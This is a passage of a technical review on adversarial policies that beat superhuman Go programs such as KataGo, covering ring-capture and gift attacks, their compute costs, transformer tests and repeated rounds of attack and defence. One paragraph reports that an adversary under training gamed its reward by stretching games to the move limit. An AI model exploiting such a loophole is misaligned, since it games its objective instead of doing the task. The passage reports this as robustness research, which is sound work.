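The main training run against the modified KataGo again started from a random network. It produced the cyclic adversary, which wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo loses a large group outright, so the outcome does not depend on how dead stones are counted. The *Cyclic attack* page of the project's website shows eight sample wins at 4,096 visits, seven of them by more than 100 points. Its two sample losses were by 155.5 and 231.5 points, because an adversary that fails to capture the ring has already given away most of the board.

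With 4,096 visits a move, the modified KataGo lost 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) to the adversary. The original KataGo, which could pass at any time, lost 973 of 1,000 (97.3%), so the adversary's success can't be a side effect of the ban on passing. The adversary still won most of its games when Wang and colleagues gave KataGo ten million visits.

A later commenter in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* thought that such a serious blunder settled the worry about technicalities. The commenter found it unsurprising in theory that an attacker could exploit a system trained by self-play, but expected many machine-learning researchers to be surprised that a network this strong made such severe errors.

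The attack took much more compute than the first. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on one V100. Wang and colleagues estimated the compute used to train KataGo by taking an earlier run, documented at 6,730 GPU-days, and scaling it up by the amount of training data the final network had used. They arrived at 15,900 GPU-days, which they intended as a lower bound, so the adversary probably needed less than 14% as much compute as KataGo.

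Most of the compute used to train the adversary went to KataGo's search. The adversary played about a million games, fewer than 2% as many as KataGo had played in training, but in the last stages of the curriculum KataGo examined up to 131,072 positions before each move. Much of that late training brought little further gain against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary was already winning 65% of its games at that setting after using 4.7% of KataGo's training compute, and 94% after using 7.6%.

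The adversary took time to discover rings. An expert player on the team reviewed games from throughout training and found no consistent strategy in the early ones, in which the adversary beat only the weakest checkpoint. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary regularly beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with single stones that KataGo could capture on its next move. KataGo often failed to detect that the large group was about to run out of liberties. Only some of these groups were rings, and the strategy almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

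From around 270 million training steps, the adversary usually relied on rings. It still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to set up rings that were doomed several moves before the capture. The expert hypothesizes that search had caught the earlier traps because the decisive mistake came too close to the capture. If so, the later training taught the adversary to set traps too far ahead for KataGo's search to find.

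### A game from start to finish

Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert, goes through a typical game in *Game analysis*. Black is the modified version of KataGo that cannot pass early, using 1,600 visits. White is a slightly earlier version of the adversary than the one that produced the main results.

The adversary plays poorly from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human in KataGo's place would have a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary begins to build a small square group in one quarter of the board that is dead by any normal standard. Elsewhere it stays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it ignores several of the adversary's moves there.

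At move 74 the adversary starts using the dead stones. Over more than 100 moves it encircles KataGo's stones in the top left, while KataGo's stones link up around the small group into a ring that connects to nothing else. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with straightforward moves and would then win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone with only a few months' experience might find those moves. KataGo does not play them, and after the adversary's move 189 no defence works. The game continues for another 109 moves, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

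*Game analysis* also follows KataGo's estimates in another game, which the adversary played against the unmodified program with 4,096 visits. At move 248, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91%, but at its next turn the estimate was below 1%. By move 254 it was above 99% again. It fell below 1% at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and dropped below 1% for good at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

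KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swings less in a typical game. According to Wang and colleagues, it stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before KataGo loses the ring. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly. For most of the game KataGo really is far ahead, apart from a danger that its network and its search both miss. If the adversary were outplaying KataGo in the usual sense, we would expect KataGo's estimate to fall as its position got worse.

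In a sample of ten games that the adversary lost, it had always built a ring or come within one stone of doing so. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let KataGo escape. Some of these mistakes occurred because the sampling search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. The expert also suspected that the adversary's general skill at Go was too low.

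### How strong the victim was

Whether these were defeats of a superhuman player depends on how strong KataGo is at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues arrived at their Elo ratings for the program in six steps:

1. An older program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals with 80,000 visits a move. They took this to mean that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which puts it about 400 points above that player's 3,845, at 4,245.
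2. The final version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, which makes 4,395.
3. The KataGo network of 2019 was slightly stronger than that version when both used 1,600 visits. They assumed that the two would also be about equal at 80,000 visits, so this KataGo gets 4,395 as well.
4. Reducing the 2019 network from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points, which leaves 3,561.
5. The network they attacked, without any search, won 27 of 3,200 games against the 2019 network at 1,600 visits. That is a gap of about 823 points and gives a rating of 2,738.
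6. Search then adds about 1,762 points at 512 visits, for a rating of 4,500.

By this reckoning KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits, and the victim that lost 97.3% of its games had 32 times as many.

The first step is the weakest, because ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins are consistent with a true win rate as low as 83%, and the four professionals it beat ranked between 3rd and 30th in the world at the time. But even if ELF OpenGo had been no better than the best human, every rating on the list would fall by 400 points, and KataGo at 512 visits would still be 255 points above that human.

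KataGo programs without search rank at roughly the level of a top-100 European player on KGS, a public Go server, which provides a separate check on the fifth step. These rankings are rough too, because people take online games less seriously than tournament games and can play the same program repeatedly until they find a way to beat it.

A similar calculation for the AlphaZero that Timbers and colleagues attacked puts its strength at 800 visits anywhere from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best human, depending on which older program the calculation starts from. Wang and colleagues therefore have a much stronger claim to have beaten a superhuman player.

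### Amateurs against the adversary

To check that the adversaries were not better players than KataGo, Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, played each of them twice, once as each colour. *Human games*, on the project's website, reports that he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the pass adversary by more than 250 points both times. The cyclic adversary also ranked at novice level against the public on KGS.

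The games against people may understate the adversary's strength. The adversary has to predict its opponent's replies, and in these games it used KataGo's network to do so, which meant its search planned for moves that people were unlikely to make. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that a better model of human play would have changed much, because their adversaries also do badly against versions of KataGo that they were not trained to beat.

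The adversaries' wins don't seem to come from general skill at Go. As the pass adversary got better at beating the newest KataGo network, its win rate against a much earlier and weaker one fell to about 22%. The cyclic adversary also began to lose more often to the tiny network it had first trained against. The team's expert doubted that this network could recognize the trap any better than its successors. When it is far ahead, it makes many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happen to save the group the adversary is trying to capture.

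## Whether the flaw belongs to one way of building players

KataGo's blunders around rings could be peculiar to its design or its training. If so, a program with a different kind of network, or one that learned in a different way, should not make them. Researchers have tested the network's role by building a different one and attacking it. The evidence about training is more scattered, and comes partly from simple games in which mathematicians know the best move and partly from games such as poker and Stratego, where researchers have long tried to make programs hard to exploit.

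### A local rule for judging groups

David Wu blames the flaw partly on KataGo's convolutional design, in which each layer mainly links neighbouring points. Information therefore takes many layers to cross a group. Wu has suggested that the network learned a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails on larger groups.

A hypothetical rule shows how a ring of stones could cause an error. Suppose the network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. The total stops at the end of a line of stones, but in a ring it can go round again, so the network counts some liberties twice and overestimates the group's safety. Nobody has shown that KataGo's network works like this, but such a rule would work well in almost every ordinary game.

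To find the source of the error, Wang and colleagues gave the network two positions that differed by a single stone, only one of which contained a closed ring. They then compared the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. The activations were still fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 they differed sharply in a few channels, each of which is a grid with one number for every point on the board.

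The researchers also gave the ring position to a later KataGo network that had trained on such rings. Its activations differed from the original network's in a pattern similar to the change caused by breaking the ring. This fits the idea that a few channels encode whether the network evaluates the ring as safe, but it is only a correlation. A stronger test would be to alter those channels directly and check whether KataGo's evaluation then reflected the danger. Even a full account of the faulty rule would not explain why training produced it.

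### A Go program without convolutions

Wang and colleagues' attack also works against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Sai, which use convolutional networks, and against Golaxy and FineArt, two closed-source programs that probably do too. To test whether convolution caused the vulnerability, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images. A single layer of this network can relate every part of the board to every other part.

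The program had 16 layers and followed a training recipe similar to KataGo's. It trained only on self-play games, so it could not have learned weaknesses from a convolutional program's games. Training took 563 GPU-days on V100 chips, or less than 4% of the estimate for KataGo.

It was slower to train than a convolutional program and weaker with the same computing power per move. But *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, estimates its Elo rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits, comparable to the strongest professionals and just short of superhuman. The team also commissioned three games against professionals, in which the program used 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7 dan, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4 dan.

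In its loss to Li, the transformer fell behind early in a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger, which had also troubled earlier Go programs. KataGo's developers had dealt with that weakness by training on hand-made positions, but the transformer had no such training. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch, which the program won. A second known weakness of Go programs had thus appeared in a new kind of network, as one would expect if the training caused it.

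Ring attacks gave the same result. The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. That rate is low, but a program of professional strength should almost never lose to an adversary that plays at novice level. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but it now tended to build small groups inside the ring and to fill the board until little open space remained. In one of these games, its inner group was in place by move 49. The transformer completed a ring around that group at move 248, could no longer save the ring by move 283 and lost it at move 335. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, also beat the transformer by capturing a ring, without a computer's help.

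The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards, where no part of a ring is far from any other. This counts against the simplest explanation for the error, that information has to travel too far between parts of the ring.

The flaw therefore doesn't require a convolutional network, although using one may make it worse. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would escape it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a partial improvement from combining the two designs. They trained two networks of ten blocks each, one fully convolutional and one with transformers in three blocks. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's success rate was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The test used stored games, so it doesn't show how the mixed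 network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. The pure transformer lost most of its games to such an adversary, but only a few to one that hadn't been trained against it.

The same experiment is evidence against blaming self-play alone. Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players on an online server, with no self-play, and most of the attacks still worked on the convolutional one. The networks are small, so this failure is less surprising than KataGo's. But large rings are probably rare in both human and self-play games. If that rarity causes the flaw, the flaw could affect any program whose training rarely includes the positions an attacker would choose, a much broader class than programs trained by self-play.

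### What self-play misses in simple games

Tseng and colleagues still suspect self-play, but it is hard to check what self-play has missed in Go because nobody knows the best move in most positions. This is much easier to check in Nim.

Nim begins with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the best move by writing each heap's size in binary and counting the 1s in each column. The nim-sum has a 1 in each column with an odd count and a 0 in the others. If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise that player can win by making it zero.

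Take heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the twos column has an odd count. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, which makes every column even. This is the only one of the twelve legal moves that wins. Any reply makes at least one column odd, and the first player can make every column even again each time until the counters run out.

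Each column is an example of the parity function, which tells whether a string of bits x₁, …, xₙ contains an odd number of 1s:

P(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) mod 2

Working out who is winning in Nim requires computing parities, and changing any single bit changes a parity. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) argues that this makes Nim unusually hard for neural networks. Part of a Go or chess board still gives some indication of who is ahead, while part of a Nim position may give none. Neural networks learn by improving on rough guesses, and in Nim a partial understanding doesn't produce better guesses.

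Self-play adds to the problem. The value head's estimates start out as guesses, so the search averages guesses, and the policy head is then trained to match the uninformed search. The next games are nearly random, so their results are often a poor guide to who was winning in a given position. Zhou and Riis had found earlier that a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network no better than chance at computing the parity of even moderately long strings.

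Their AlphaZero-style program learned to play well on very small boards but became much worse as they added heaps. On large boards, neither its policy head's moves nor its value head's predictions of the winner were better than chance. Adjusting the training settings hardly helped. They put the practical limit at fewer than ten heaps, though they would have expected more than fifty, and a person with pencil and paper can play fifty perfectly.

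Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which is strong in actual play, from an expert, which finds the best move in any legal position. They found that Leela Chess Zero struggled to find the winning move in chess positions where it depends on a parity-like calculation. In most chess positions, the search makes up for the network's errors. In a Queen Mary University of London summary of the work, Riis concludes that "impressive performance alone is not proof" that a system has learned the principle behind a game.

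In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu found a similar gap in Connect Four, which mathematicians have solved completely, and in Chomp. Chomp players take turns breaking pieces off a rectangular bar, and whoever takes the poisoned corner square loses. As in Nim, a winning player must always leave the opponent a position whose value, in a certain numbering, is zero. An ordinary AlphaZero played both games well, but it failed to keep to the best line in Connect Four and did not consistently leave a zero position in Chomp. When the researchers added correct moves from a perfect solver to the training, the program came much closer to the best play, and it played perfectly on at least one size of Chomp board.

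The two groups explain the problem differently. Zhou and Riis mainly blame the network, which has trouble learning parity from any source. In Chomp, a network could learn the right moves once someone supplied them, so the problem seems to be what self-play taught it. KataGo looks more like the Chomp case, since later versions learned to handle the original attack when their training included rings.

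None of these experiments is an attack, because the researchers compared the programs' moves with a known solution and did not train an opponent to exploit the errors. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) also stops short of an attack. It used an automated search for starting situations in a football video game where a strong program called TiZero did much worse than a reference player. Such work can find blind spots more thoroughly than a trained adversary can, but it cannot show that an opponent could steer a game into one, as the cyclic adversary does to KataGo.

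Chess is the obvious place to look for another case, because its engines are far beyond human level and Leela Chess Zero learned by self-play. No published adversary seems to reliably beat a strong chess engine. The attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained for chess beat only an early version of their program. Chess engines may be more robust than Go programs, or few people may have seriously tried to attack them.

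### Regret and randomness

Researchers who work on games with hidden information had reason to distrust self-play long before the attack on KataGo. A poker player who always bluffs in the same situations becomes predictable, so good play has to be partly random. Simple self-play may cycle between strategies without settling, and Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) that the resulting strategies can be maximally exploitable.

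Regret minimisation avoids this. A player's regret is the difference between what it won and what it would have won by using the best single strategy throughout. Suppose two players have met many times, and that each has an average regret of at most ε per game. Let x and y be their average strategies, and let u be the first player's average winnings. The first player's low regret means that no strategy earns more than u + ε against y. The second player's low regret means that no strategy can hold x below u − ε. Therefore

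(best result against y) − (worst result for x) ≤ 2ε

The pair's exploitability, averaged over the two seats, is half of the left-hand side, so it is at most ε. As regret falls towards zero, so does exploitability.

Counterfactual regret minimisation applies this idea separately at every information state, which is everything a player knows when making a decision. It is the standard method for solving games with hidden information, and programs based on it have beaten professional poker players. Its guarantee applies when a computer can keep a table of all the information states. In larger games a neural network has to replace the table, and the guarantee no longer applies.

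Early attempts to bring such guarantees to neural networks looked promising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) introduced a method that reliably came close to a Nash equilibrium in a small poker game, where an ordinary learning algorithm did not. But researchers had few ways to compare such methods in larger games, and they often reported results from matches between programs, which can mislead when the results are non-transitive. Another common approach is to train a fresh exploiter against the frozen program, as in the attacks on Go. *NashPG* (2025) does this for its larger games, but the resulting measurement is only a lower bound on how exploitable the program is.

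Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exploitability exactly for five mid-sized games, including a version of Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games have millions of information states. Over 7,000 training runs, the methods built on regret minimisation or on best responses to past strategies did no better than fairly ordinary self-play, provided that the self-play included enough regularisation. In one such method, each new strategy π is the one that maximises

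(expected winnings) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, current strategy)

where KL measures how far apart two strategies are. The middle term keeps the program close to a reference strategy ρ, often one that picks moves at random, and so stops it from becoming predictable too soon. The last term limits the size of each step.

This matters for the special-case view, whose supporters expect a better training method to remove the flaw. In these games the better method was still self-play, but it encouraged more random play. It is unclear whether this would help in Go. Perfect play in Go does not require randomness, so a program could have exactly the right amount of it and still misjudge rings. But a program that keeps trying unusual moves might come across more rings.

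### Stratego without a measured worst case

Stratego is the largest game in which researchers have aimed for unexploitable play. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with only 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so the search methods that work in poker are infeasible.

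Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned through a modified form of self-play. The method changes the rewards so that each player pays a penalty for departing from a reference strategy:

new reward = r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(a′) / π′_ref(a′))

Here r is the ordinary reward, π(a) is the player's probability of choosing its action a, π_ref(a) is the reference strategy's probability of choosing the same action, and the terms with a prime are the opponent's. With this penalty, learning settles at a single point instead of cycling. That point isn't an equilibrium of the real game, so the method makes it the new reference strategy and starts again. Repeating this provably leads to a Nash equilibrium in the idealised version.

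DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online site for Stratego, and placed third in its rankings. Perolat and colleagues describe it as robust against opponents who try to exploit it, but they did not measure that robustness. They say that computing a best response in Stratego is intractable. The robustness claim therefore rests on a proof about the idealised method and on two weeks of play against people.

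Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, arranged a harder human test for a later program, Ataraxos. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, over three weeks so that he would have time to look for weaknesses. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen.

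Ataraxos also learned by self-play, with strong regularisation at first and less later. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the regularisation too quickly, the program improved rapidly, then lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit. This is evidence that the details of self-play affect robustness. But the final program's exploitability is unknown, and 20 games against one person can't replace testing with a trained attacker. For example, professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but apparently nobody exploited its trouble with rings until the adversary revealed it in 2022.

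The same caution applies to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026). The paper's program for Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information, learned by plain self-play in seven days on four GPUs. It led all ten weekly rankings during a two-month public trial and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Its strength makes it a good target for an adversarial attack, but nobody seems to have tried one.

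### Trained exploiters against leagues and champions

Another way to improve on self-play is to train against a varied population of opponents. In fictitious play, each new strategy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) repeatedly compute an equilibrium among the strategies found so far, train a best response to that mixture, and add it to the collection. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar used a league in which some agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the others, a role similar to that of adversarial policies.

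The most direct test of these methods comes from fighting games. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a Princeton thesis, reports experiments from a project first published in 2024. The researchers used several methods to train agents to play Street Fighter II and froze the highest-rated agent from each. They then trained a new exploiter against each frozen agent until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives separate results for agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

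| Training method | Best Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the built-in computer opponent only | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning independently | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, but learning at different speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
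| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

League training and PSRO produced clearly stronger players, but they barely reduced the exploiter's success. The league took about fourteen times as many training steps as the independent agents, and its left-hand agent still lost 94% of its games to the exploiter, compared with 96% for the independent left-hand agent. With three runs per method and a spread of several percentage points, that difference could easily be chance. In a game with equal sides, a 94% win rate means an exploitability of at least 0.44, out of a maximum of 0.5.

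However, these agents were not superhuman. The game's built-in opponent, rated 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right, could beat most of them. People could also beat them fairly consistently by crouching defensively and kicking low at the right moment. The experiment shows that a league does not guarantee robustness. A league as large as AlphaStar's might be more robust, but Ding's results don't measure that.

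Pokémon battles provide a somewhat stronger victim. *VGC-Bench* (2025) tested the best agent for each of four numbers of teams, and an exploiter trained for three million steps won almost every game against all four. The most capable of the four learned by imitation and then by fictitious play. It won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships, although strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games.

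Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, tested attacks on programs with and without search in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. The game's champion program, ByteRL, chooses moves without search. Rubin repeated an earlier attack on ByteRL, and the resulting exploiter won 90.1% of its games once training levelled off. Rubin then built an agent that imitates an existing program but searches ahead before it plays. One version was about as strong as ByteRL, winning 50.5% of its games against it, but an exploiter trained in the same way won only 61.9% against this version. A stronger version, which won 56.6% of its games against ByteRL, lost 69.3% to its exploiter.

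Search made a large difference here, whereas in Go it often fails to protect KataGo even at ten million visits. Rubin's exploiters trained for 250 rounds by one method, so a better attacker might have exploited the programs more. Still, the results show that two evenly matched programs can differ by 28 percentage points against an attacker, and that the stronger of two programs can be the more exploitable, as Timbers and colleagues had found with their two versions of AlphaZero.

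Wang and colleagues suggest trying population methods or DeepNash's algorithm in Go, as do Tseng and colleagues. Such training might discover the cyclic attack without human help and remove the weakness before anyone could use it. No one appears to have trained a superhuman Go program this way and then attacked it, so the special-case view's most important prediction remains untested. The test would take a lot of compute, because population methods train a new best response at every round, and training just one successful best response in Go, the cyclic adversary, took 2,223 GPU-days.

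## Whether defenders can close the gap, and at what cost

A developer who already has a strong Go program can try repairs that take fewer resources than training a whole population of players. The program can search for longer before each move, or it can train on the positions where it loses. By one standard, such repairs are good enough if they keep increasing the resources needed for the next attack and the defender has the resources to continue. Tseng and colleagues tested this by attacking a series of defended versions of KataGo.

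### What would count as success

The team gave exact definitions of the three kinds of robustness it was looking for.

Human robustness concerns blunders that a person would avoid. Suppose an observer who knows everything about a game can stop it at any point and ask a human of ordinary skill to make some of the program's moves. The program is human-robust if there is no point at which the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer picks the moment because the human may not know when a blunder is coming. The better result must be intentional, so lucky habits don't count. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can happen to stop an adversary from using them later, but they lose this protection once they learn that the captures are unnecessary.

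The definition applies only to a particular set of opponents, because no program could meet it against an imagined opponent that beats every program but resigns as soon as it detects human help. Tseng and colleagues consider opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing power and gray-box access. None of the defended programs they tested was human-robust against these opponents. An amateur can stop the cyclic attacks almost every time by capturing the adversary's group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

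Training-compute robustness is the price of a working attack. For a victim π it is

R_p(π) = min { C(a) : a beats π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games }

where C(a) is the computing power needed to train adversary a, which may use no more computation per move than π does. Any successful attack puts an upper limit on this number, because a cheaper attack may exist that nobody has found. At p = ½ the limit is never higher than the cost of training π itself, since a program wins half its games against its own copy. If the attacker can simply copy the victim's weights, the price is zero.

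Training the original cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days on V100 chips, about 10% of the 21,681 GPU-days that Tseng and colleagues estimate for training the KataGo network it beat. The earlier estimate for that network was 15,900 GPU-days, but it did not account for the extra search that KataGo used in its later training games.

Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim searches more. For comparison, the team measured how quickly the victim improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the victim improves much more slowly against the adversary, search is failing to correct the mistake the adversary exploits.

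### More search

The original cyclic attack weakens very slowly as KataGo searches more. Wang and colleagues' adversary won 97.3% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million, which is more than 2,400 times as much search as the first setting.

Eleven doublings of search raised KataGo's win rate against the adversary only from 2.7% to 28%. If an ordinary opponent won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, three or four doublings should be enough for KataGo to draw level, or somewhat more if the gains shrink at high visit counts. Such an opponent would be about 620 Elo points stronger than KataGo, and the KataGo project estimates on its training site that each doubling of speed is worth perhaps 150 to 250 points at settings of several hundred visits.

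The cyclic attack is hard to stop with more search because the fatal mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. The defender also has to run the extra search on every move of every game, while the attacker only has to train once.

Tseng and colleagues found that, as the victim searched more, the performance of their strongest adversaries against defended versions of KataGo also declined more slowly than that of a copy of the victim. Some of their other attacks became far less effective, so the value of search depends on the attack.

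### Training on ring positions

KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic attack with adversarial training, adding attacks, or positions taken from them, to a program's training games. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. Go players online then found other kinds of ring that fooled the program. The developers added those too, and the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

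The defence stopped the original adversary from winning any games. But that adversary was a fixed attack, trained before the defence existed. A real attacker would use an adaptive attack, trained or adjusted against the defended program.

By May 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for five months. Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against that month's network, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. By December 2023, KataGo had received 3.3 times as much of this training. After another round of retraining, the adversary won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

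In February 2024, David Wu added positions from this adversary to the training data. By May, the adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, although it had never faced more than 1,024 visits in training. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped training to save computing power.

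The defence changed the attacks. The adversary that beat the December network almost always built the same shape inside its ring, which the researchers take as a sign that KataGo had learned to handle many alternatives. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network used a bigger, oblong ring. A person who could handle one of these rings could easily handle the other.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives an example of why rings are hard to learn. Players judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false, because the stones around it are not securely connected and its owner may eventually have to fill it in. In a ring, those stones can be connected around the ring instead. Two eyes that look false may then keep the whole group alive, a shape players call a two-headed dragon. People can find this confusing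 at first but usually understand it once someone explains it. A network has to learn it from examples, and in ordinary games nearly all the examples support the simpler rule.

Retraining can also move a program's blind spots. KataGo's release notes for *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describe a network that trained for several months on small-board games, many starting from positions that earlier networks had misjudged. In some fast tests it was up to 200 Elo points stronger on the 9x9 board. According to the notes, however, it has "randomly different blind spots" and probably plays a small proportion of variations worse than before. It also became worse at full-size Go.

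### The gift attack

The retrained adversaries described so far all started from one that already used rings. To look for a different kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues took a version of the original adversary from early in its training, before it relied on rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned an attack that does not involve rings.

Suppose KataGo is White. The trick goes as follows:

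1. White has a single stone in a tight spot and adds a second one beside it, although Black can now capture both. This is the gift.
2. Black captures the two stones by playing one stone of its own.
3. White would normally capture that stone in return. But this would leave the board exactly as it was before the gift, so the superko rule forbids it.
4. White has to play elsewhere, and one of Black's dead groups comes back to life.

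KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves superko forbids. The gift would have gained nothing under other rules either, because White's recapture would only have restored the earlier position.

The adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the team estimates this network becomes superhuman. Its win rate dropped sharply beyond 1,024 visits. Pelrine, the team's expert, suggests that the attack works only if KataGo searches the area closely enough to play the gift but not closely enough to find what follows, and that more search makes this balance harder to maintain. A cyclic attack doesn't need this balance, since it works better the less KataGo searches around the ring.

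The adversary's training also had a loophole. At one stage the adversary prolonged 59% of its games with repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. The adversary stopped only after the researchers counted such games as losses, and later as worse than ordinary losses.

After learning of the gift attack, Wu checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so the weakness probably predated the ring training. He added examples to the training data in February 2024, and the adversary then lost all 200 of its test games against the May network at 512 visits.

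### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had added new positions after each attack became known. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up by training attackers and defenders in turn, hoping that eventually there would be no new attacks left to find.

The team started with the undefended KataGo network of 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they first trained the victim until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. It played 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill at Go. They then froze the victim and retrained the adversary to beat it. They ran nine rounds, ending with the training of the ninth adversary against the final victim.

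At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, though it rarely reached 100%. It could also beat the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from all previous rounds. Every victim was still easy to beat when it used very little search.

Every adversary still won by capturing a ring, but they differed mainly in the group inside it. One adversary built a very large inner group, others used a small one, and two relied on ko fights, in which the players take turns capturing single stones. The final adversary tended to build a small diamond. These changes make almost no difference to a human defender, but the victim had to train again for each one.

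The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. At 65,536 visits, the victim examined about a thousand times as many positions as the December 2023 network needs to be superhuman.

The table shows what each side spent, in V100 GPU-days, and the most search that each adversary faced during its training.

| Round | Defence | Attack | Most victim visits in the attacker's training |
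|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The attacks became harder to train. In the first round, 238 GPU-days of training produced an adversary that could compete with a victim using 1,024 visits. In the ninth, 1,005 GPU-days produced one that could compete only with a victim using up to 512 visits. Part of the increase was avoidable. The researchers think they wasted 420 GPU-days in round four by starting the adversary's training against the wrong opponents.

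The victims of rounds five, six and eight were not particularly robust, even though the adversaries trained against them did badly. The ninth adversary beat those victims too, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably kept refining the first attack that worked instead of looking for others.

### Two fresh attackers

The final victim had trained against only one line of adversaries, so the team also attacked it with new ones. One of these started from the same early version that had led to the gift attack and never played the victims from the intermediate rounds, but it still ended up attacking rings.

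This adversary leaves many of its stones open to capture and lets KataGo build a ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two parallel pairs of stones, one point apart. It is normally very hard to cut, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points between the pairs, the owner can connect at the other. Near the end, the adversary threatens to cut a joint, and KataGo connects it. This fills KataGo's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones the adversary had left open.

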